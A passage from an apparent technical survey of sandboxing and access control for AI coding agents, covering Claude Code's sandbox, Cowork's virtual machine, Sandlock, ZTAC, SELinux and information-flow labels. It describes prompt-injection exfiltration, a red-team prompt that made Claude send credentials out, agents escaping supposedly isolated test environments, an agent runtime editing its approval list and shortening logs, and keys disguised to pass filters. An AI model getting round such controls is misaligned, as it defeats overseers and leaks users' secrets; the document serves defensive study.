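With these settings, tests fail if they need the database password in the secrets file. If the developer allows access to that file again, every sandboxed command can read it, because the limits are the same for the test program and every other program in the sandbox.

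The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. It does not cover:

- the built-in tools that read, edit and write files
- the web-fetching tool
- tools connected through MCP
- computer use, in which Claude operates applications on the user's real desktop

Permission rules and prompts control these tools instead. A user can run an MCP server inside the same kind of sandbox, but has to set that up separately.

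Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker does not work inside it, so Anthropic suggests that users exempt Docker commands. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it unsandboxed, subject to the normal permission process. Users can turn this option off. If the sandbox can't start at all, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unconfined. This default is not fail-safe, but a setting makes Claude Code stop instead.

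A sandbox falls short of mandatory access control if users can widen its limits. Claude Code combines the lists of writable directories from all levels of settings, so a user or a project can add directories to those a company has approved. Administrators can make themselves the only ones able to change the lists of approved sites and of exceptions to read restrictions. Otherwise, users can widen these limits too.

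### What containers and virtual machines share with the host

A container packages a program with its own file tree and runs it apart from the rest of the machine. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) cautions that people call both "isolated" although their boundaries differ and fail in different ways. The main difference is that containers share the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs its own. Willison's *6th January 2026* (2026) recommends a field guide by Luis Cardoso that sorts sandboxes on this basis.

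| Environment | Kernel that handles system calls | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The kernel, the user account and all files that the rules leave open |
| Container | The host's | The kernel and any directories the user mounts, or makes visible inside |
| Container with gVisor | Mostly gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host kernel for gVisor's own calls, and any mounted directories |
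| Virtual machine | Its own | The hardware, the hypervisor that divides it up, and any mounted directories |

An attacker who finds a flaw in the host's kernel may be able to break out of a process sandbox or an ordinary container. In a virtual machine, the same attacker would control only that machine's kernel and would still need a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. But a stronger boundary doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside it. If the developer mounts the secrets file in a virtual machine with an open network, the agent can leak the file without attacking any kernel.

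Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three products with different boundaries. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the container after each session. The container has no access to the user's files, which protects them but limits the work Claude can do on them. Claude Code uses the process sandbox because developers need the agent to work on their own machines and can usually judge whether an unusual command is safe.

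Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work, can't rely on such judgement, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine. On the user's computer, the machine can access only Claude's configuration folder and a folder that the user selects. The user's credentials stay outside it. Users can mount a folder as read-only or allow changes but no deletions, which limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

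Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers outside, partly because some had to communicate with other programs on the computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, and the virtual machine does not limit what they do.

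Isolation also blocked some monitoring. Companies often install software that watches each computer for attacks, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these logs don't replace live monitoring.

### Failures at permitted routes

Anthropic found the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor dependable, while its own newer components failed. The proxy checked only where requests were going, and it allowed requests to Anthropic's servers because Cowork has to contact them. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. A replacement proxy also checks that each request carries the session's own credentials. Anthropic concluded that approving a site gives the agent access to every function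 the site offers.

The coding agent has the same problem with the issue tracker, where the approved function is posting text that anyone can read. Claude Code's standard proxy cannot inspect that text because it does not decrypt traffic. It identifies a site by the name the requesting program supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach an unapproved site by giving a false name. Companies can replace the standard proxy with one that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

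Outsiders reported three other flaws, in which Claude Code acted on a downloaded project's configuration before asking whether the user trusted the project. The sandbox could not have helped, because the code ran before any trust decision. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user agrees before acting on the configuration.

In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt disguised as routine work. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that detect when an agent departs from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

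Also in 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of real organisations from environments that were supposed to be isolated. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) notes that a working network route does not show whether an agent has permission to use it, and that a written statement of scope does not confine a process until someone turns it into enforceable rules.

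### Fixed rules and run-time decisions in Sandlock

Some limits are known before a command starts, such as the directories it may change. Others depend on facts that emerge only while it runs. Sandlock assigns each decision to the earliest point at which it can be made reliably:

| Decision | When | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Which directories a command may read or write, and which network ports it may use | Before the command starts | Landlock |
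| Which system calls are always forbidden | Before the command starts | Seccomp filter |
| Whether to allow a connection to a named host, a particular web request or the start of another program | While the command runs | Supervisor outside the sandbox |

For a decision of the last kind, the kernel pauses the process and notifies the supervisor. A network address is stored in the process's own memory, so another thread of the same program could change it after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel reads it again. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself. It looks up each approved hostname only at the start, so a name can't lead to a different address later.

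When Sandlock can't enforce a rule safely, it blocks the operation. It also won't start on Linux versions before 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs. Claude Code, by default, continues without a sandbox if it can't start one.

The supervisor also lets the agent's runtime tighten the limits partway through a command. For example, installing packages requires the network but running the tests may not, so the runtime can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng treat the program's name only as a signal, since an attacker can rename a program. The protection comes from the network restriction, which applies whatever the program is called.

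Sandlock can also create a new sandbox for each tool call. The command that runs the tests could read the secrets file but have no network access, while the command that posts the comment could reach the issue tracker but not the file. An MCP server can confine each call in the same way. This is practical only if sandboxes start quickly, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Wang and Zheng report start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for launchers such as bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (a lightweight virtual machine), 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights.

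In Sandlock, commands can pass data directly from one sandbox to the next, so a task can read private data in a stage without network access, then use the network in a stage that can't read that data itself. Sandlock controls what each stage can access but not what the first stage passes on. If the first stage passes on a password, the second can send it out, so whoever designs the stages has to prevent such leaks.

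The evidence for Sandlock's security is preliminary. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as an attempt to read a forbidden directory, and all ten gave the expected result. These checks confirm that the basic rules work, but they don't measure resistance to an attacker who looks for gaps. Wang and Zheng tested performance in more detail. A database ran at full speed, within measurement error. Supervised network messages took 55 microseconds for a round trip instead of 20, a negligible delay compared with a call to a language model. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

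Sandlock assumes that the host kernel has no exploitable flaws. Wang and Zheng still recommend a lightweight virtual machine for hostile programs from many customers.

### What agents can still do under restrictions

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work such limits cost. They tested twelve combinations of a model and an agent program on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task at each policy level. Their framework describes restrictions on the network, the file system and privileges separately, but the experiment did not test each one alone. It compared three cumulative levels:

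- **Control:** the agent had full administrator rights (known as root), an open network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent ran as an ordinary user, with no other new restriction on its work.
- **Full policy:** the agent could reach 205 approved domains and its model's provider, could write only in a few directories, and could not regain privileges.

Agents learned of the limits only through ordinary error messages. Under the full policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its costs rose by 21.4%.

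Part of that loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused about three quarters of the drop in success, while the network and file limits accounted for only 1.8 points. An agent on the developer's laptop usually runs as an ordinary user already, so a sandbox there might reduce success less than it did in the benchmark. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark's tasks are designed for an agent that controls its whole machine.

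The losses were concentrated in tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. For the 50 tasks where it still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be noise. For the other 32, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose by a factor of 2.59. An organisation can therefore run known solutions under a proposed policy to predict where agents will struggle before it pays for any agent runs.

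Davidovich and colleagues ran one cheap agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the full policy. With the policy, the success rate on the first task stayed at 84%, but the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the second task, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The extra cost came mainly from workarounds. When one way of getting a tool failed, the agent typically built the tool from source or looked for a substitute.

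The agents, none of which was under attack, also kept trying after being refused. Under the full policy, runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a privilege limit.

The study measures how much the limits interfere with the agent's work, but not how well they protect. Its full policy let the agent read every file that its account could read, and approved 205 domains, each with functions that an attacker could try to misuse. A policy that also hid secrets and approved only a handful of sites would limit the damage more, but might also interfere more with the agent's work.

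### Whether agents need new isolation tools

The Linux developer Colin Walters (2026) argues in *Agent security is just security* that much of the new work on sandboxes for agents is unnecessary, because containers have let users grant a program "this, but not that" for well over a decade. The user starts from full isolation and adds only the files that the program needs, read-only where possible. Walters thinks Landlock is most useful when a program inside a container or virtual machine uses it to restrict itself further, and that it can't replace either of them. But he thinks credentials probably do need new tools, because prompt injection makes it much easier to get secrets out of an agent than out of most other programs.

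Other researchers object that nobody can write the right list of permissions in advance. *Sapien*, by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst (2026), describes an assistant with a tool for sending money. The assistant needs the tool when the user asks it to pay a refund, but should not have it when the user asks for an inbox summary. A fixed policy must allow the tool in both cases or forbid it in both. Wang and Zheng make the same argument about package installation and tests. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, by Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, proposes sandboxes that check a policy at run time, guided by automated analysis of each tool's code.

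*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar view of the OpenAI incident from Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois. He thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of a long test, although the risk changed as the agent gained new abilities.

Walters mainly discusses how to enforce a boundary, while his critics discuss how to choose one. A container can enforce a different policy for every task if somebody writes the policy and starts a new container each time. His argument is strong for jobs with stable needs, and the *Permission Denied* results partly support it, since one fixed policy left 82 of 89 varied programming tasks solvable. It is weaker for a general assistant, whose next request may need a permission that the current one should not have.

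Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, recommends putting a fine-grained process sandbox around the agent to protect the home directory, and running the sandboxed agent inside a disposable container to protect the rest of the system.

Neither approach solves the coding agent's problem with the secrets file. Suppose each command has its own sandbox, so that the tests can read the file and only the comment tool can reach the issue tracker. If a test prints the database password in an error message, the runtime adds that output to the model's context. The model can then include the password in a comment, which the comment tool can post without opening the secrets file.

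## One checkpoint that decides on files and programs, not on their names

Permission rules and sandboxes often fail because they approve a piece of text that turns out to mean something else. Claude Code's rules, for example, match the words of a command, but the program that runs interprets those words by its own rules. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published attacks on coding agents to this mismatch and presents a system designed to prevent it.

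### Names and what they lead to

A name, in Commey's sense, is whatever a check inspects, such as a file path, the text of a command or the wording of an approval request. The object is what takes effect afterwards, such as the file that the kernel opens. Policies use names because models produce them and people can read them. Names and objects can come apart at five layers:

| Layer | Name that a check approves | Object that takes effect | Why they differ |
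|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | The path in the request | The file that the kernel opens | One file can have several names, and a name can lead to a different file later |
| Command arguments | The text of a command | Everything the program does with its arguments | An option can make a command that normally only reads write files or run code |
| Repository configuration | A routine version-control command | Programs that the project's own settings tell the version-control tool to run | The settings may arrive with a downloaded project |
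| Files for other tools | The path of a file that the agent writes | A program that an editor or another tool runs later | The other tool has its own way of recognising what to run |
| Approvals | The request that a person approved | The request that runs | Its arguments, or the files it refers to, change after the approval |

Commey cites a flaw in six coding assistants that involved the first and last layers. A file in the project was a link to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialog showed the link's name, but the assistant wrote to the linked file. Commey also cites seven sandbox escapes. In most of them, the agent left a file in the project and a tool outside the sandbox later ran it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

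Approvals can fail even when the rule behind them is correct. *Approval Laundering* (Yang Wang, 2026) describes agent programs that run a call without checking that the earlier approval covers it.

The gap predates AI agents. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) described it in Janus, a sandbox that paused a program's system calls and checked them against a policy. If another process changed a link after the check, the kernel granted access, "but not the access that Janus approved". Working out the file's full path first did not solve the problem, because a process could still change the directories along that path before the kernel opened the file. One remedy was to have a separate process open files on the program's behalf, as the sandbox in *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) did.

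A compromised agent makes the old problem worse because it can create misleading names as needed. The problem also arises without an attacker. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied cases in which an agent uses one tool to check something that may change before the agent acts on it with another tool. They rewrote prompts, monitored the sequence of calls and merged some pairs of tools into one. According to a review by Rashidi (2026), *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, these measures together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%.

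### The cell and the broker

Commey's system is called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox where it can load its own program, read its own signing key and connect to one local socket. The socket connects to the broker, a program that reads and writes files, starts other programs and makes web requests for the agent. Even the agent's messages to its language model go through the broker.

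The cell can't read the project's files directly. Direct access would be faster, but reads of sensitive files would then bypass the policy meant to control them. The agent can still find out whether a file exists and how large it is, even if the file is outside the project.

The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate:** The broker checks a digital signature that ties the request to one cell, and rejects old or repeated requests. Every process under the developer's account can connect to the socket, so without signatures one agent could pose as another.
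2. **Resolve:** The broker works out which file, program or network address the request leads to. For a file, it follows any links and notes the number that identifies the file on the disk.
3. **Decide:** The broker compares the resolved object with the policy, which allows the request, refuses it or requires approval.
4. **Hold:** A request that requires approval waits for a person. The reviewer sees the resolved object, so a request to read a harmlessly named link to the secrets file appears as a request to read the secrets file.
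5. **Execute:** The broker opens the path one directory at a time and stops if it meets a link. Before reading a file, it checks that the file's number matches the one it noted earlier.
6. **Record:** The broker writes a signed log entry before it acts and another afterwards. If it can't write the first entry, it does not act.

The agent can attach an explanation to a request. Reviewers see it, but the broker never uses it to decide.

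Checking a file at the moment of use is harder for writes than for reads, because the broker first confirms which file is there and then replaces it. If the file changed between these two steps, the broker could replace one it hadn't checked. ZTAC prevents this by handling one request at a time and ensuring that no program it started is still running between requests. But ZTAC doesn't control the developer's own editor, so Commey's guarantee does not hold if the editor changes the project during a request.

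The default policy has 26 rules for paths inside the project. Reading or writing a likely password or key file requires approval, as does writing a file that another tool would run. The broker refuses any direct write to the version-control system's internal data. It allows access to any path that matches no rule, so Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults apply at the edge of the project but not within it. The agent can therefore read or change a password file with an unusual name without approval.

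### One policy at two enforcement points

When the coding agent asks to run the tests, the broker can identify the test program but can't tell from the request which files the tests will open. It therefore starts every program in a separate sandbox and generates the sandbox's rules from the same path rules it applies to direct requests.

The broker applies the first rule that matches, while Seatbelt applies the last, so ZTAC reverses the order of the rules when it translates them. An exception to a rule then works the same way in both places. Roy's permission rules and sandbox covered different routes to a file. In ZTAC, the developer adds a rule once, and it applies to both direct requests and started programs.

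Where the two differ, the sandbox is stricter:

| | Request to the broker | Program that the broker starts |
|---|---|---|
| A file that requires approval | Waits for a reviewer | Refused |
| A rule that restricts only reading | Restricts reading | Blocks writing as well |
| A directory that a restrictive rule names | The rule covers the files inside | The program also can't create, rename or remove the directory |
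| Network | Addresses in the policy | None |
| Starting other programs | Programs in the policy | None |

A running program cannot request approval in ZTAC, so the sandbox refuses any action the broker would hold for approval. The limits on writing and on directories prevent a program from evading a rule by renaming files or directories. A renamed file might no longer match the rule that protects it, and renaming a directory has a similar effect on everything inside.

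The sandbox identifies files by name, so when a file has two names on the same disk, the sandbox may have a rule for only one of them. The broker therefore refuses to start any program while the project contains such a file. This also blocks some harmless projects, such as a copy that shares files with the original directory.

Commey tested the broker and the sandbox on 52 combinations of path and access type. All gave the expected result, including three in which the two were meant to differ. The test covers the rule translation well, but Commey chose the cases, so it can't show how the two behave in cases Commey didn't anticipate.

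The stricter sandbox would stop some of the coding agent's ordinary work. If the developer put the database password in a protected file inside the project, the agent could ask for approval to read it, but the tests could not read it at all. The tests also could not connect to a database over the network. In Roy's project, the compiler must read files that the agent must not. ZTAC can't express that rule, because a program the agent starts never gets more access to a protected file than the agent has without approval.

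### Why the agent's own process needs confinement

The broker can check only the requests it receives, and an unconfined runtime can open files without sending it a request. ZTAC can't rely on the runtime to send every request, because it assumes that the attacker controls the runtime as well as the model.

When Commey ran the full broker without the cell's sandbox, all ten attacks in which the agent's process acted directly succeeded. The process read a private key, opened its own network connections and started a shell. It also edited the broker's list of approvals to approve its own request and shortened the log to hide what it had done.

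*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out three conditions for a reference monitor, and these failures violate two of them. The monitor must run on every access, but a file read can bypass the broker. The programs the monitor controls must also be unable to alter it, which the edited approval list violates. ZTAC's broker meets both conditions only because the cell blocks every other route. Sandlock, by contrast, trusts the runtime that sets up its sandboxes.

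### The trusted code and the missing Linux version

Anderson's remaining condition is that the monitor be small enough to verify. He judged that GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. ZTAC has 3,164 lines of trusted Rust code: 2,753 for the broker, 84 for the program that launches cells, and 327 shared by both. Lines of Rust and machine instructions aren't directly comparable, but ZTAC's own code is short enough for one person to read in full.

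The code that has to work correctly is much larger than Commey's count, which leaves out libraries that check signatures, match patterns and make web requests. ZTAC also depends on the macOS kernel and on Seatbelt, which Commey did not test for escapes. Apple has deprecated the interface that ZTAC uses to start Seatbelt, meaning it discourages new use, although other agent sandboxes also rely on that interface. Commey used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to help write and test the software, and supports its security claims with tests and code review but no formal proof.

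ZTAC runs only on macOS. On Linux, the features other sandboxes use could confine the cell, because it needs so little access. The sandbox for started programs is harder to reproduce because Landlock can't exclude individual files from a directory it allows. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the project without the protected files, or adding a supervisor like the one in Sandlock, but has built neither.

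*Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT* (Suess, 2026) proposes a change to Landlock that could remove part of the difficulty. It would add a rule that gives a directory less access than the directory that contains it. It would also block renaming or removing the directories above the restricted one, similar to the protection ZTAC had to add on macOS. However, a Landlock rule applies to a file or directory that already exists, whereas ZTAC's rules are patterns that also cover files created later.

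Using ZTAC with an existing agent would also require replacing the agent's tools with calls to the broker. Commey tested ZTAC with scripted requests and has not connected it to an off-the-shelf agent.

### Eight flaws in ZTAC itself

While writing attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the earlier attacks had missed. Seven were gaps between a name and an object:

| What ZTAC checked | What could still change or differ |
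|---|---|
| A request that a reviewer had approved | The file that the request referred to |
| A set of code changes that a reviewer had approved | The changes actually included |
| The full path of a file | The directories along the path |
| The files inside a protected directory | The name of the directory |
| The capital letters in a new file's name | The file that another tool opens, because macOS usually ignores capitals |
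| A file name copied into the sandbox's rules | The rules, because part of the name could act as a new rule |
| One name of a file | A second name for the same file, which the program sandbox did not recognise |

The eighth flaw was an ordinary bug in which a setting meant to block outside comparison programs broke the normal command for comparing versions of a file. Commey fixed all eight flaws and added a test for each. Commey also closed three other gaps, including one that let an agent repeat an old request after the broker restarted.

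The seven gaps are strong evidence that the problem is hard to avoid, since each was inside a check that Commey had treated as an internal detail. Similarly, a mistake in how Janus tracked network connections lasted for several years, even though experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and others reviewed it.

It is harder to infer from these flaws how many more remain. Commey reports that extending the set of attacks kept revealing new misleading names. Anderson warned that when a team tries to break into a system, fixing the flaws it finds does not show that it found them all, and finding none leaves the system's security unknown. So far only Commey, ZTAC's author, has looked for flaws in it, so a review by outsiders would be more informative than further tests by Commey.

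### Limits of deciding on objects

Even a correct broker needs a rule for each kind of file that another tool might run. ZTAC's rules cover files that Commey knew about, such as editor tasks and the settings of other coding agents. If a tool runs some other kind of file, the policy has a gap until someone adds a rule. No such rule can deal with tests or build instructions that the agent has to edit as part of its job, so someone has to review those changes to tell whether they are safe.

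Network access decisions still depend partly on names. The broker approves a host by its name and port, so if an approved name resolves to a machine inside the company's network, the agent could reach that machine.

The broker also can't tell what an approved message really contains. It searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a known type of key, so it catches a key sent unchanged. In Commey's tests, 2 of 74 attacks succeeded against the full system, and both disguised a key in messages to an approved address. Commey suggests either barring any cell from having both sensitive data and a way to send it out, or tracking data from the moment the agent reads it until it leaves.

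## Labels that the operating system attaches to files and processes

In Commey's tests, two disguised keys got past ZTAC's broker because an outgoing request doesn't show where its contents came from. Labels can supply part of that history. A label is a mark on a process, file or piece of data that the policy uses instead of the item's name or location. If the kernel passes labels on whenever processes exchange data, it can refuse a network connection because of what a process has read, or what an earlier process read and then wrote to a file.

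### Secrecy labels and Denning's lattice

The theory comes from work on military computers, where a label has two parts: a classification, such as secret, and a set of categories, such as nuclear. One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's categories. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave security and compromise precise meanings. The model that grew out of their work has two rules, which Stanford University's notes summarise as "no read up" and "no write down":

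- a process may read a file only if the process's label dominates the file's
- a process may add to a file only if the file's label dominates the process's

The first rule stops people from reading documents above their clearance. The second rule is needed because a general with top-secret clearance may run a program that somebody else wrote, and that program can read everything the general can. The rule stops the program from writing to any file with a lower label, so it can't copy a top-secret document to a place where less trusted people would find it.

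In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) put such rules into a general form. A policy has a set of classes and a relation A → B, meaning that information in class A may flow into class B. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two sources. In one of Denning's examples, the classes are sets of properties drawn from medical, financial and criminal. A report based on a medical file and a financial file gets the class {medical, financial}, and may go only to places whose class includes both properties. Under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes A and B have a lowest class that both may flow into. This class is their join, A ⊕ B.

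The relation also has to be transitive: if A → B and B → C, then A → C. This lets a policy cover programs that its author has never heard of. Suppose the developer forbids the flow from the secrets file to the internet, and some process p has read the file:

- since p has read it, secrets → p must hold
- if p → internet also held, then secrets → internet would follow
- the policy forbids secrets → internet, so the kernel must refuse p → internet

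The same argument applies whether p is the shell, a test or a package the agent has just installed. Blocking channels one at a time, as in Stanford's virus-scanner example, requires a list of every way two programs can communicate. With labels, the developer states one forbidden flow, but the kernel must still recognise each channel to block that flow.

### Integrity labels

Labels can also protect files from corruption. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of what is now called the Biba model, gives each process and file an integrity level, which reflects how far people trust it. In all three of its main policies, a process may change only files at or below its own level. They differ in what happens when a process reads something less trustworthy than itself. For the coding agent, a stranger's issue has low integrity and the source code has high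 integrity, with these results:

| Policy | When a process reads lower-integrity data | Result for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses | It can't read the issue |
| Low-water mark | The process sinks to the level of the data | It reads the issue and can no longer change the source code |
| Ring | The process keeps its level | It reads the issue and can still change the source code |

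None of these suits an agent whose job is to fix a bug that a stranger reported. The first two keep it from doing that job, and the third relies on the agent to check what it reads, which a compromised agent won't do.

MITRE admitted that the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior". A process can lose access to files it needs by reading something at a lower level, and the only remedy is to restart it. In a variant where files' levels can also drop, careless reading and writing would eventually bring every process and file down to the lowest level.

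LOMAC, a later system for Linux and FreeBSD, brought the low-water mark to ordinary computers using just two levels, and ran into a version of the same problem. Stanford University's notes describe a user who lists the running processes and pipes the list into a search program. The listing program reads low-integrity data, drops to the lower level, and can then no longer write to the pipe that connects it to the search program. LOMAC therefore treated programs joined by a pipe as one job, so that both dropped together.

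Purdue's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, points out that a process can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Integrity labels therefore help less against an agent with aims of its own, which could put a bug into the source code before reading any outsider's text.

### Type enforcement in SELinux

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is a widely used form of mandatory access control built into the Linux kernel. Its most common rules use types, which are labels without any order of rank. The rule that lets a web server read its own pages looks like this in simplified form:

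```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file read;
```

The web server's process has the type `httpd_t`, and the files in its page directory have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. Red Hat's *Using SELinux* explains that a policy rule lets the process access those files, but no rule lets it access files of type `tmp_t`, which are in the shared temporary directory. SELinux blocks any access that no rule allows, so an attacker who takes over the web server still can't open the temporary files. The administrator controls the policy, which the kernel loads when the machine starts. The kernel consults SELinux only after checking the ordinary file permissions, so SELinux can restrict access further but can't grant access that those permissions deny.

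A file keeps its type whichever path a program uses to reach it, which avoids some of the mismatches between names and objects that Commey described. Types can also express something close to the rule Roy wanted. A policy could let the compiler's type, but not the agent's, read the protected source files, and still let the agent start the compiler. But the agent has to see the compiler's messages to fix errors, and SELinux does not check what they contain.

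Writing such a policy takes a lot of work. The policy on Fedora, a version of Linux, has about 73,000 rules, according to Stanford University's notes. In the configuration in those notes, ordinary users log in as "unconfined", so SELinux would add little restriction to a coding agent that a developer starts there until somebody writes a type for it. SELinux also stores its decisions for reuse, so they can depend on the two labels and the kind of access but not on details such as the amount of a payment.

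### Fixed labels and labels that propagate

SELinux type enforcement checks each access separately. If one process may read secrets and write notes, and another may read notes and use the network, a secret can leak through the notes even though the policy allows every step. Fixed secrecy levels prevent this, but someone has to choose the levels in advance. A coding agent assigned the same level as the secrets file could never post to the issue tracker, even on days when it doesn't open the file.

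Labels that propagate postpone that choice. A process takes on the label of whatever it reads and passes its own label to whatever it writes. The agent therefore loses network access only after it reads the secrets file, as under the history-dependent policy of Lu and colleagues. The label also spreads to any later process that reads the agent's files, which a restriction on the agent alone would not cover.

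Denning calls fixed labels static binding and changing labels dynamic binding, and considers a purely dynamic system impractical. If users' labels could rise too, an uncleared user could gain top-secret clearance by opening a top-secret file. Some labels therefore have to stay fixed. For the coding agent, the internet's label is fixed, so the internet never becomes a permitted destination for secrets. McLean (1987) thought that a model with only fixed labels would be too confining, and noted that the Bell–LaPadula model as published does not forbid label changes.

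### How ContractWarden tracks what a process has read

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, apply propagating labels to agents on Linux. Before a task starts, somebody declares the files and directories that matter, which the system calls assets. A person then confirms one of three settings for each:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `allow` | ContractWarden adds no restriction |
| `deny` | The task can't open, change, rename or delete the asset |
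| `no_egress` | The task can use the asset, but whatever acquires its label can't send data over the network |

A language model may suggest the settings, but only the person's choices take effect.

Each process or supported object x then has a state with two parts:

S(x) = (L(x), E(x))

L has one bit for each active task, up to 64, and shows which tasks may have influenced x. It does not record which secret was involved. E is a single bit that equals 1 if x may not send data off the machine. When two states meet, the kernel combines each part by bitwise OR, so a bit is 1 in the result if it was 1 in either:

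(L₁, E₁) ⊔ (L₂, E₂) = (L₁ OR L₂, E₁ OR E₂)

This is Denning's join for a simple lattice, and the kernel applies it on three occasions:

- when process P starts process Q, S(Q) becomes S(Q) ⊔ S(P)
- when P gains write access to object O, S(O) becomes S(O) ⊔ S(P)
- when P gains read access to O, S(P) becomes S(P) ⊔ S(O)

Suppose process A belongs to the task of fixing the bug, and process B to a separate task that publishes documentation. The secrets file has the setting `no_egress` for A's task. In the table, the first bit of L stands for B's task and the second for A's.

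| Event | S(A) | S(note) | S(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (01, 0) | (00, 0) | (10, 0) |
| A reads the secrets file | (01, 1) | (00, 0) | (10, 0) |
| A writes a note | (01, 1) | (01, 1) | (10, 0) |
| B reads the note | (01, 1) | (01, 1) | (11, 1) |
| B tries to use the network | (01, 1) | (01, 1) | Refused, because E(B) = 1 |

B never opened the secrets file, and the note may have an ordinary name and be in a directory that everyone can access. B also picks up A's bit in L. The kernel refuses an operation when any bit in L matches a `deny` setting on the target, so B is now subject to A's prohibitions as well as its own.

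A path rule can't produce this result. If, in a second run, A read the project's public documentation instead of the secrets file and wrote a note to the same path, B would still make the same requests to read the note and then connect to the same address. The system should refuse the connection only in the first run, but a rule based only on the program, path and operation must treat both runs the same way. The rule's author could forbid B to read notes or use the network, but either restriction would also stop the harmless run.

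Three details of the design keep processes from avoiding their labels. A new task cannot start until ContractWarden has installed the task's settings and read them back, so no untrusted code runs unlabelled. ContractWarden identifies a file by its number on the disk, so a second name for the file, which ZTAC's program sandbox could miss, leads to the same labelled object. The kernel also checks E when a process creates a network socket, when it connects and each time it sends data. Without the check on sending, a process could open a connection, read the secret and then send it over that connection.

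### Rules with conditions in ActPlane

ContractWarden has a fixed set of three settings. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, offer a small language in which people or agents write their own rules. A rule names a source, a target operation, an effect, and if needed a condition on earlier events. A rule for the developer's secrets file would look roughly like this:

```
source SECRET = file "/home/dev/secrets.env"

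rule keep-secrets-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has data from the secrets file."
```

The first line defines a label. A process that reads the file acquires the label, and from then on the kernel blocks its attempts to connect. The text after `because` goes back to the agent, which would otherwise get only an unexplained error. A label's source can also be a program or a network address. The developer could therefore label everything that has received data from the internet and forbid it from writing to the shell's start-up file. This would be a narrow form of MITRE's low-water mark.

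Conditions on earlier events cover rules about order, which are common in the instruction files that Zheng and colleagues collected from 64 projects. A team may want the tests to pass before the agent records its changes:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "src/**"
```

The agent meets the condition for committing once the test program finishes successfully, but any later change to a source file cancels this. The system has to record these events because the commit command looks the same whether or not the tests have run.

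There are three effects. `Notify` only informs the agent. `Block` stops the operation before it happens, so the agent can try something else. `Kill` ends the process only after the operation, so it is a poor choice for preventing an irreversible deletion or upload.

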